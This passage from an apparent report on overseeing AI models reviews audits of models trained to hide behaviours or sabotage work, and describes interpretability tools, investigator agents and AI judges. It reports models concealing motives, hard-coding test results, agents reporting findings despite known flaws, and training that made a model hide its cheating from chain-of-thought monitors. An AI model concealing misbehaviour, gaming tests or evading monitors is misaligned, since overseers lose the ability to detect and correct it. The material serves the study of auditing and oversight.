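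The study tested old models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on only 20 cases each. The prompt also encouraged the error by asking why the agent had chosen its action, which assumes there was a good reason. Raval and colleagues did not try a neutral question, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to an ordinary failure rate. An overseer can avoid this wording by asking whether an action fits the evidence before asking for reasons.

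### Tests that an explanation can fail

Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A feature label suits such tests because it is a general claim rather than a verdict on a single transcript, so counterexamples count heavily against it.

The simplest test of a label is whether a reader who knows nothing else about the feature can predict which new passages activate it. The result can depend on how the passages are chosen. In the invented Space Shuttle case, suppose the reader sees 100 passages and the feature is active in 50 of them. If those 50 come from the feature's strongest activations, the reader might identify all of them, plus 48 of the 50 inactive passages, for a score of 98. If they come from the whole range of activations, only about 29 will concern the Space Shuttle. The reader would then identify only those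 29 and the same 48 inactive passages, for a score of 77.

Researchers therefore need to set the pass mark and decide how to choose passages before they test the label. The label scored 77 on the fairer test, so it fails if the pass mark is 80. A researcher who saw that score before setting the pass mark could easily decide that 75 was good enough.

Negative examples are texts in which the feature should be inactive if its label is right. Random passages make the test too easy, because most have nothing to do with the label and almost any label will pass. Near misses are much more useful. For a feature labeled "Space Shuttle", these include passages about shuttle buses and aircraft carriers. If the feature is active on them, the label may be too narrow. Researchers should also look for passages about the Space Shuttle where the feature is inactive, since the label may be too broad.

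The tests so far show only when a feature is active, and a feature can accompany a behaviour without causing it. To test for causation, researchers intervene on the feature by suppressing or strengthening it, then see how the model's output changes. If a feature really represents the Space Shuttle, suppressing it should change what the model writes about the shuttle but not what it writes about aircraft carriers. According to Lee and colleagues, interventions often change several behaviours at once or work on one input but not on a similar one. Different features can also produce the same change, so it is hard to tell which one is the cause.

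A feature may seem important because removing it changes a model a great deal, yet be an accident of one training run. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined features that researchers might select because of such large effects. Many of these features mainly reproduced one dominant pattern in the model's activity, and they differed when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from another random starting point. Repeating the training is therefore a sensible check before interpreting such a feature. The paper also offers a way to select features that are both important and reproducible.

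### Scoring explanations by counterfactual experiments

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) applied the idea of prediction to whole explanations of behaviour. A good explanation should help someone predict what a model would do if its prompt were different. Researchers can check this, unlike the true cause of a behaviour, by changing the prompt and running the model again. Anthropic's investigators did much the same when they reran Mythos 5 with edited evidence.

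The researchers first needed many examples of model behaviours whose causes had been tested. They ran models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collected 30 responses to each. An AI agent picked out unexpected behaviours and tried about 10 to 15 edits to each prompt, measuring how often the behaviour occurred after each edit. A separate judge then assessed whether the experiments supported the agent's explanation. Each investigation cost about $2.

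In one case, Gemma 3, an open model from Google, had to explain a short program. The program's function takes two inputs, "max" and "min", and adds "min" to a random number below "max", so inputs of 10 and 2 give whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses, treating "max" as the upper limit. The names caused the error, which appeared in only one of 30 responses after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

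Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into claims that an edit would change a behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had changed it by no more than 15, and left out claims in between. The false claims were plausible because the investigating agent had chosen each edit as worth trying.

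Another AI model then played the part of the tool's user. It read the original transcript and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of three interpretability tools up to five times:

- An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's internal activity.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes the activity at a chosen token in ordinary sentences, like the tool that Anthropic's investigators used on Mythos 5.
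- A sparse autoencoder lists the most active features at a chosen token, with their labels.

Each score below is the chance that the user rated a random true claim as more probable than a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect judgment would score 1.

| Evidence available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
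| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

*Scores cover 1,294 claims about Gemma 3.*

None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model and did not change with more tool calls or better prompts. The tools reversed Claude's answer on 8–16% of claims, so it was not simply ignoring them. Most reversals were towards "this edit will have no effect". With the natural-language autoencoder, Claude's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

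In one case, a plausible description misled Claude. A user asked Gemma what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming anyone. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the only place it appeared in the prompt, the default setting of an unrelated function. Without the tool, Claude had noticed where the name came from. The natural-language autoencoder, however, described the activity at that point in terms of famous streamers, which fits because xQc is one. Claude then concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference, and it lowered its estimate for the true claim from 56% to 32%.

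The tools sometimes helped. Gemma had wrongly explained a fragment of code as a trick to stop the compiler from optimising it, and the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Gemma had memorised this association. Claude then correctly predicted that the error would persist without the surrounding code. But the tools almost never gave the link between a cause and a behaviour, which appeared in the autoencoder's output for only three of 479 true claims. The user usually got two relevant concepts and had to guess how they were connected, which made it easy to invent a plausible explanation.

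### How far the result extends

In earlier tests, the same kinds of tools have helped auditors find hidden quirks that researchers had trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves a concept active even when it is unrelated to the prompt. An auditor looking for a secret word, for instance, can check for concepts that appear in the model's activity but not in the text. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is usually something ordinary in the prompt, so the concepts involved don't stand out. Success at finding planted quirks is therefore weak evidence that a tool can explain an ordinary failure.

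Defenders of the tools often say that they are meant to suggest hypotheses, which people then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues tested this argument on four published cases where the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five hypotheses. The published cause was among the first three hypotheses in at least 60% of attempts for every case, and in all ten attempts for most cases. This is a fair challenge to the defence, though the researchers knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions. The tools may still be valuable for scanning many transcripts for something odd, which the study did not test.

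The study has other limits. Its questions can be settled by a rerun, so nobody needs an interpretability tool to answer them. They stand in for harder questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. The researchers also barred the tools from intervening on the model, because that would have been close to running the experiment. The final set included only behaviours with a fairly clear cause. But if a tool adds nothing when the cause is clear, there is little reason to trust it in cases where nobody can check its answers.

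A model's explanation of its own behaviour was not a reliable substitute. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their responses, and the models improved a good deal. But a different model trained on the same data did just as well, so the researchers found no sign that a model can draw on special knowledge of itself. They also trained models to write full explanations, which helped weak readers but misled strong ones with confident predictions that were often wrong.

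### What naturalistic researchers proposed for users of AI

Naturalistic researchers have usually tried to improve users' understanding of the system, not just the explanation. *Naturalistic Decision Making Tools* (Klein, 2020) lists the field's methods for practitioners, including the Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), a set of tools intended to help people who operate AI systems understand them better. Klein places AIQ under training, beside ShadowBox. Treating it as training makes sense if the problem is that users don't know what a tool can do, as with the data scientists who could not explain the charts.

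Klein gives little evidence for AIQ. His only reference is a column he wrote for *Psychology Today*, whereas for ShadowBox he cites an empirical evaluation. His list is a quick, informal survey, so the lack of a trial there does not show that the toolkit fails, but an organisation adopting AIQ for its auditors should measure whether they become better at judging transcripts.

The list also includes measures for explainable AI that Klein developed with Robert Hoffman and others. They cover trust, users' satisfaction with an explanation, qualities of the explanation such as clarity, and how well users understand the system. Satisfaction would have been a poor guide in the 2020 study, where data scientists felt they understood charts that hid problems they had missed. The Space Shuttle label would also score well for clarity.

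Measuring understanding is more demanding. Users explain how the system works, and a researcher calculates what percentage of their concepts and statements also appear in an expert's explanation. A user who makes ten statements, eight of them matching the expert's, scores 80%, but a user who makes only two, both matching, scores 100%, so the researcher also needs to count what the user left out. The method also assumes the expert is right. That is reasonable for a diagnostic program with known rules, but an expert explaining a language model's features may be relying on the same doubtful labels as the user. Predictions about edited prompts avoid this problem because researchers can check them against the model's behaviour.

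### The missing human studies

Little of the evidence covers both people and current tools. Kaur and colleagues tested practitioners using charts of a small income model, while Karvonen and colleagues tested tools for language models with AI models as the users. Raval and colleagues assessed explanations but did not ask operators to act on them. A person might be more sceptical than Claude about a paragraph on famous streamers, or even more convinced by it.

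A useful trial would give three groups of auditors the same transcripts. The first group would see only the transcripts. The second would also see feature labels with the strongest examples, and the third would see labels with examples from the whole range and a few near misses. Each auditor would predict the effect of several edits and rate their confidence. Comparing the last two groups would show whether contrary examples make auditors more accurate or only less confident. Researchers could also test the untested claim about timing by varying whether auditors see the labels before or after writing down their own explanation. The trial needs cases with known answers, and Karvonen and colleagues have published thousands of them.

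## AI agents that audit other models

Researchers also need cases with known answers to test whether an audit works. In an auditing exercise, one team trains a model to have an undesired behaviour and to conceal it. An auditor who doesn't know the behaviour investigates the model and reports what they find. The first team can then check whether the auditor was right.

The best-known exercise uses a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. (A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training.) Some preferences were harmless, such as liking recipes that include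 chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so.

To win, an auditor who notices the model's odd use of chocolate must also discover that the model does such things because it believes reward models score them highly. In data/frame theory, the odd behaviours are the data, and the motive is the frame that explains them.

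*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the model's hidden motive. Expert auditors are scarce, and each can attempt an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers can restart an AI agent on the same exercise as often as they like, so they can measure how often a method succeeds.

### One investigation or many

In July 2025, Anthropic reported giving this exercise to an investigator agent, an AI that questions and tests another model to find undesired behaviour. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the motive in 13% of runs under realistic conditions. One of its main weaknesses was fixating on early hypotheses. Anthropic then ran many agents in parallel and had another AI process combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

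An agent that commits to a wrong explanation early may spend the rest of its run on it. Another run might open with a different question, see different evidence and avoid the mistake. If each of n independent runs has a probability p of finding the answer, then:

P(at least one run succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each run independently has a 0.13 chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is about 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. These figures are upper limits on pooled success, because whoever combines the reports still has to recognise the correct one. A majority vote would often fail, since on average only one or two of the ten runs would be right and several of the others might agree on the same wrong answer. Whoever combines the reports therefore has to compare the evidence behind them.

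Independent runs can't correct a mistake that they all make. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with a newer agent, agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training did better than agents that could search all the training data. The invented Oxford documents were in the first-stage data, but the agents seemed to assume that misbehaviour comes from later training, and mostly searched the later data when they could. More copies of the same agent would probably have started in the same wrong place. Giving some runs access to only part of the data, or a different starting assumption, might help more.

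The repeat also tested natural-language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity in sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with this tool found the motive in 12–15% of runs without access to the training data. Agents without the tool succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. These figures are not comparable with the 13% from 2025 because the agent and set-up were different.

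The tool mainly helped agents connect a behaviour they had already seen to the motive behind it, and did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests on ordinary behaviours, the same kind of tool almost never helped make that connection, perhaps because planted behaviours stand out more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, so the size of the advantage depends partly on that change.

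### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A single auditing exercise cannot show which tools work in general, so AuditBench includes 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some flatter every user or invent citations about AI safety. Others behave normally in most conversations but favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, or give Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise.

Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in four ways. They trained half the models on conversations that displayed the behaviour and half on documents that described it. They then trained every model not to admit to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. They report that models trained on documents originally admitted to their behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, and that the stronger method reduced this to about 2%.

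The investigator agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and could converse with the model it was investigating in all 13 set-ups. In 12 of them it also had another tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each set-up, for a total of 11,648 runs. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. This test is lenient because an agent can pass without knowing which of its guesses to believe.

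| Tool added to conversation | What the agent can do with it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Talk to the model | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | Have the model continue plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | Have the model write what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | Choose the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
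| The same three techniques, with the agent's own prompts | As above | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | Read about test conversations run by another AI auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Alter the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

*An earlier summary of the study gave about 37% for conversation alone.*

The three most successful tools all used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, ran them all, and gave the agent the results. The same techniques made no difference when the agent had to write the prompts itself, so the improvement seems to come from the number and variety of the prompts.

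User sampling, for example, exposed the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. When the model had to write users' messages, it often invented users who worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of this model and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely through conversation alone.

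Much of the advantage came from models trained on documents. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded in more than 80% of runs on these models, perhaps because asking a model to continue a document helps retrieve what it learned from documents. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training, no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

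The usefulness of interpretability tools also depended on the training. The study tested five tools that read or alter internal activity. With the weaker concealment training, they raised average success from 40% to 47% on models trained on documents and made little difference on the others. With the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four points. They could still be very useful in particular cases. Through conversation, the agent discovered that one model was sceptical of AI regulation in only one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which listed features about AI governance and regulation, and in 14 with an activation oracle, which answers questions about internal activity.

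### Why good evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator, by having an AI judge decide whether a tool's output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often did not make the agent more successful. Hindsight may explain part of the gap, because the judge already knew the answer, and clues look more obvious to someone who knows what they mean. The researchers give three other reasons, each resembling a difficulty people have with sensemaking.

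Agents often underused their tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could choose the first words of the model's answer, they often picked words the model would probably have written anyway, so they learned little. In both cases, they failed to elaborate a frame. The junior doctors similarly rarely looked at Isabel's advice, but they were also busy with patients, while the audit was the agent's only task. Designers could have software use the tool for the agent, as the generated prompts did.

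Noisy tools also distracted agents. Petri, an automated auditor, ran test conversations with each model, and the agents could read summaries of the 50 most concerning or bizarre conversations. Most of Petri's standard tests are about sabotage, so the summaries suggested ideas such as self-preservation, which were usually irrelevant. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and in half of these runs they used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. Compared with agents without the summaries, they found excessive deference to users more often (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but concern for animal welfare less often (37 runs, down from 60).

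The summaries seem to have anchored the agent, much as misleading early articles anchored intelligence analysts. The agent failed at the questioning stage, and questioning is something experienced Army officers did more than novices. Unlike people, the agent starts each run with no memory of the last, so it can't learn from experience that honesty steering makes models report faults they don't have. Researchers could include this in its instructions.

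Finally, agents had trouble turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. Sparse autoencoder features showed the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became increasingly excitable during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents interpreted it as sycophancy.

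This resembles the difficulty people have in seeking a new frame. In the Kosovo bus experiment, experience did not help participants guess that families were making the decision. But those participants knew they had to explain a collapse in the number of riders, while the agents had to work out which of a chatbot's many behaviors was strange. A tool that compared the model with an ordinary version of itself might make the strange behavior easier to see, if such a version exists.

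### Confirmation bias in language models

The way agents choose what to test could cause them to fixate on early hypotheses. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Failing to Falsify* by giving language models a version of Wason's number puzzle. A model has up to 45 turns and states its current guess at the rule before every test.

The researchers chose starting numbers that fitted four rules. For example, 79, 43 and 31 fit "all prime", "all positive", "never increasing" and "at least one prime". A model that guesses "all prime" might test 7, 5 and 3, but these also fit all four rules, so the answer can't distinguish between them. If it tests 8, 6 and 4, a "yes" rules out "all prime" and "at least one prime", while a "no" rules out the other two.

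Jhaveri and colleagues measured confirmation bias by dividing the number of tests that contradicted the model's current guess by the number that agreed with it. They tested eight models, three of them both with and without written reasoning, for 11 set-ups in total. Without any special instructions, the ratio ranged from 0.14, or about one contrary test for every seven supporting ones, to 0.72. Success rates ranged from 6% to 73%, and set-ups with higher ratios tended to succeed more often.

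They then gave the model two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. The first, "think in opposites", was to reverse one property of its last test. The second, "dual goal", was to find two rules, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't, with the two groups given the neutral names DAX and MED.

| Average success | No special instruction | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
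|---|---|---|---|
| With written reasoning (six set-ups) | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Without written reasoning (five set-ups) | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Both instructions helped models that reasoned before answering. In one such model, the ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.54 with one instruction and 0.77 with the other. The dual goal made models that didn't reason first slightly worse, perhaps because they had trouble tracking two rules.

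Contrary tests are only part of the explanation. Written reasoning increased success in all three models tested with and without it, even though they ran proportionally fewer contrary tests when using it. As Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge, the hidden rules were also generally broad, which favours contrary tests. The models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current models make this mistake.

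The researchers also trained models on answers produced under the "think in opposites" instruction. The trained models did better even when they weren't given the instruction, including on a different task, working out which objects switch on a machine. The smaller of two models also became better at correcting its own mathematics after learning that an answer was wrong, and its final success rate on one competition rose from 33% to 60%. Jhaveri and colleagues did not test the instruction or the training on audits. The instruction would be easy to adapt. For example, an agent that suspects flattery could show the model some obviously poor work as well as good work.

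### Abandoning a correct verdict

Choosing better tests doesn't help if the agent ignores the results. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges to decide whether other agents had completed their tasks. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. In some runs, the judge's instructions included a note that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached a confident verdict. That verdict always contradicted the one the same judge had given without the note.

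A note about the work led an AI judge to reverse up to 40% of its correct verdicts. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied, then failed the work anyway. In between 67% and 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge likewise stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Smaller models more often invented evidence or stopped looking too soon. Even a hedged remark by someone who had only skimmed the work led judges to reverse about one in ten correct verdicts.

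The judges gave up a good explanation without contrary evidence, which is the reverse of fixation. The officer in Afghanistan also relied on authority, accepting an account of the governor only after a trusted leader supported it, but that leader had at least met the governor.

Brown and colleagues tried to protect one of the Claude judges with a line telling it that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. Harmful reversals fell from 18% of correct verdicts to 5%, but helpful reversals also fell, from 30% of wrong verdicts to 12%. If the judge would get 80 of 100 cases right without a note, the misleading notes would reduce that to about 72, and the warning would raise it to about 78. The warning is worthwhile in this example, but it would prevent more helpful corrections if the notes came from a reviewer who was usually right.

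Agents can also ignore problems they find in their own work. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, analysed 800 runs of AI agents carrying out scientific projects. In 82.5% of them, according to an AI judge, the agent identified a critical flaw when reviewing its work and then reported its conclusion unchanged. Fei and colleagues treat this category as less certain than some others because human experts found it harder to agree on. If the figure is roughly right, asking an investigator agent to criticise its own findings will often achieve little. Software could block the report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. This would not help if the agent had never thought of the correct explanation, because its record would contain nothing to compare with the wrong one.

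### Background information given to the auditor

An auditor's background material can influence its search from the start. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for reward hacking, here meaning unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. They tested four pairings of auditor and target model, running about 20 audits per pairing for each type of background material. A panel of AI judges scored the behaviour from 1 to 10.

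Some auditors received an existing software project to make their tests more realistic. In the two pairings where scores were not already near the minimum, the average fell from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8. Others received records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark, and scores rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. A short description of the benchmark produced most of this increase without the records, probably because auditors learned from it what kind of situation would bring out the behaviour.

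Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on the two other behaviours they studied, and the benchmark material had no effect when they described reward hacking differently. A low score from an automated audit may therefore mean only that the auditor built the wrong kind of test. Pooling results across runs would not reveal this if every run received the same material. Runs that all begin with the same reviewer's note are also not independent, so it makes sense to withhold such notes from at least some of them.

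### Audits that include people

In January 2026, Anthropic tested a human auditor and an automated agent together on five models, three of which the company had trained to sabotage its work (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). The agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, with scores and summary reports. The auditor, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs and classified all five correctly.

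The agent's reports and average scores alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of notes. For example, if ten transcripts out of 2,000 score 9 for sabotage and the rest average 3, the overall average is 3.03. The auditor found the saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

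Pooling therefore needs a way to preserve rare findings. Combining many runs made Anthropic's investigator agent more successful, but the evidence of sabotage got lost when the agent combined many transcripts. One safeguard is to have a person read the most extreme cases, though this trial had only one auditor and its saboteurs did not try to hide. The three saboteurs would also have stood out if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released models.

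*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports a larger trial in which 71 people tried, with and without AI assistance, to make a model fail. The assistance included a tool that suggested scenarios to try. With it, the average proportion of successful attempts rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Thirty people did better with help, six did worse, and the other 35 never succeeded with or without it. The suggestions gave people new directions but also shaped the attempts they wrote themselves, so auditors who share such a tool may look in similar places. The trial measured whether people could provoke failures, which is easier to assess than whether they understood the cause.

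### Planted faults and real ones

All the exercises with hidden behaviours use faults that researchers planted, which may make the faults easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training might not leave such a trace.

Some planted faults may also be too weak to test an auditor fairly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and far more often than the untrained model, Qwen3-14B, did. AuditBench's main results come from models based on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, so the failures may not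 apply to those results. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 of the Llama models showed their behaviour more often than the original did, but even a rare behaviour can meet that standard.

The agent's weaknesses also limit what the exercises can show about people. Anthropic developed and tested its 2025 agent on the same exercise, so the results may be unrepresentative. The agent also had trouble keeping track of a long investigation, which a human auditor with a notebook would find much easier. A tool that improves an agent's results by organising its notes might therefore do little for a person.

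## When a tool should push an overseer toward contrary evidence

A tool should challenge an overseer more often when the overseer's first impression is less trustworthy. Kahneman and Klein argue that expert intuition can be trusted when the situation offers valid cues and the expert has practiced with clear feedback. Only some AI oversight work meets both conditions, and valid cues are becoming harder to find.

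### Cues that change with the model

A fire gives off smoke whether or not commanders watch for it, but training an AI model can remove the sign of a problem without fixing the problem.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for cheating also reached the model's written reasoning. Cheating here means taking a shortcut that earns reward without doing the task properly. Over the run, terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheats the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that counted suspicious terms would have recorded a large improvement while the model was cheating more.

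In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before. This suggests the penalty was the cause, though one small run can't show how large the effect would be in a released model. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

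The change also made silence about cheating weaker evidence of honest work. If the model never writes about cheating when it works honestly, silence was about nine times as likely in an honest attempt as in a cheating one at the start of the run (1/0.112), but less than three times as likely by the end (1/0.364). A reviewer who had learned from the early transcripts to trust silence would trust it too much in the later ones. An open admission would still be strong evidence of cheating.

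Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that monitoring a model's written reasoning may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two of the reasons. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning gives a reader less to check, and a model that can control what it writes could leave out the part that matters. Models became better at solving problems without written reasoning when they predicted text better before later training, and also with some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase a model's control over what it writes. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but OpenAI expects models' reasoning to become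 harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

Overseers may not know that a cue has weakened. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control over its written reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark that measures this did not exist. The problem extends beyond reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on the British AI Security Institute's pre-release tests, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

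A record of what a model did should stay useful for longer than the model's account of why it did it. If a model uploads a package, complete logs will show the upload. But actions often leave the motive unclear, and Anthropic's July and September verdicts on Mythos 5 disagreed about the motive. An oversight tool could help by showing when someone last tested each cue it displays, and on which model. A reviewer who sees "no mention of cheating" would then also see that the previous model didn't mention a third of its cheats, or that nobody has tested the cue on the current model.

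### Whether overseers learn if they were right

Reviewers get little feedback on their verdicts, and what they get is probably lopsided. If a reviewer flags a transcript, a colleague may investigate and report that it was a false alarm, but usually nobody rechecks a transcript the reviewer clears. Over time this could teach reviewers to flag less, even if they were already missing real misbehaviour.

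Long experience would not necessarily correct an overseer's mistakes. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts, who had plenty of opportunity to learn which players succeed but still paid too much attention to a player's appearance and too little to important statistics. Transcript reviewers could similarly give too much weight to reasoning that is tidy and sounds responsible.

Auditors get better feedback on some questions than on others. An auditor who thinks a test environment is broken can repair it, rerun the test and know within hours, but may never find out whether a model knew that its target was real. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring should detect, and a reviewer could easily be skilled at spotting the mistakes but not the strategies. A tool can safely help an auditor recognise a broken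 test faster, but it should not accept their impression of what a model knew as readily, however many transcripts they have read.

### The quick test

Experienced people do not question every recognition, and they could not do their jobs if they did. Cohen, Freeman and Wolf (1996), in *Metarecognition in Time-Stressed Decision Making*, describe how they combine recognition with critical thinking. In this model, recognition comes first, and a quick test decides whether to act on it or examine it. According to Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, people start to question when three things are true:

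- They can afford the delay.
- A mistake would be costly.
- The situation is unfamiliar or uncertain.

Someone who starts questioning an explanation looks first for gaps in it, then for conflicting evidence, then for assumptions that may not hold. They respond to problems by collecting more information, searching their memory or changing an assumption. Fixing one problem can expose another, so they repeat the cycle until the harm from further delay would outweigh its likely benefit.

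Cohen, Freeman and colleagues (1996), in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, describe an American commander defending a port. The enemy force to the north has a skilled commander and good equipment for crossing rivers, but poor roads. The force to the south has a weaker commander, but excellent roads and a run of recent successes. The American commander expects the attack to come from the south. Then the southern force moves some of its troops north and destroys a bridge in the path of its own advance, and both forces stop using their radios.

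The commander could explain each event as deception. But each explanation adds an assumption, and someone who lists them together can judge whether the whole story is still believable. Cohen and colleagues think experienced officers use conflicting evidence this way. They object to Bayes' rule partly because it combines the evidence into a figure such as "70% hostile", whereas an officer may find the bad assumption that caused the conflict. They describe a useful habit fairly, but an analyst can both calculate the odds and look for the bad assumption.

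The Mythos 5 transcript would have passed the quick test in July. The model had reached real companies, so a wrong verdict could have serious consequences, and its remark about the real internet was unresolved. Spending a few more days on the work would probably have been acceptable. The July explanation had no obvious gap, but it relied on the model's own account.

Once the quick test calls for a challenge, the tool needs specific questions to put to the reviewer. Anthropic describes on its Alignment Science blog how its reviewers distinguish a model that missed a harm from one that saw the harm and went ahead. They consider what the model appeared to believe, which alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning (which they treat cautiously), and how its behaviour changed in similar runs or when they removed something from the situation. These would make good prompts for a transcript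 reviewer. The question about changes in behaviour is the most valuable because its answer does not depend on the model's own account.

### Trials of training in how to question

The quick test describes what experienced officers seem to do. Cohen and colleagues derived it largely from interviews and observation, which don't show that other people would judge better if they learned to work this way.

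The 1996 Army trial is the best available test. It included 43 officers and mainly compared 29 who received 90 minutes of training with eight who received none. In the first half of the training, officers recalled a time when they had been completely sure of an assessment. The instructor then made them produce other explanations, each of which revealed an assumption in the old one. Cohen and colleagues call this technique the crystal ball. In the second half, officers recalled a time when events had surprised them and practised reinterpreting the surprising evidence or building a new explanation around it.

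The officers then read about the invasion of an island nation. They rated how much they agreed with a given assessment, read new information, rated their agreement again and explained both ratings in writing. Cohen and colleagues report that training made the officers' arguments more accurate without making the officers less confident or too quick to react to new information. The detailed results are more modest. Trained officers wrote significantly fewer statements that neither supported nor opposed the assessment, but the groups did not differ significantly in the number or overall quality of their arguments.

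The most interesting result is that training seemed to reduce both fixation and its opposite. Officers tended to keep an assessment too long on some problems and to give it up too readily on others. Morrison and colleagues had feared that training anaesthetists against fixation would make them switch aimlessly, and this result is some evidence that it need not. But the result comes from two selected problems for each tendency, and with a control group of eight, one or two unusual officers could change it.

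The trial also did not teach officers the quick test, which Cohen and colleagues name as a skill that later training could add. Their results therefore offer some support for teaching people how to question an assessment, but little evidence on whether people can learn when to question one. An organisation could let software decide when, provided the organisation knows how much time and effort a challenge takes and how often it helps.

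### What a challenge costs

Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain serious misbehaviour. The reviewer catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 980, or 98 transcripts. The reviewer clears the remaining 886, including the four with misbehaviour that went unnoticed.

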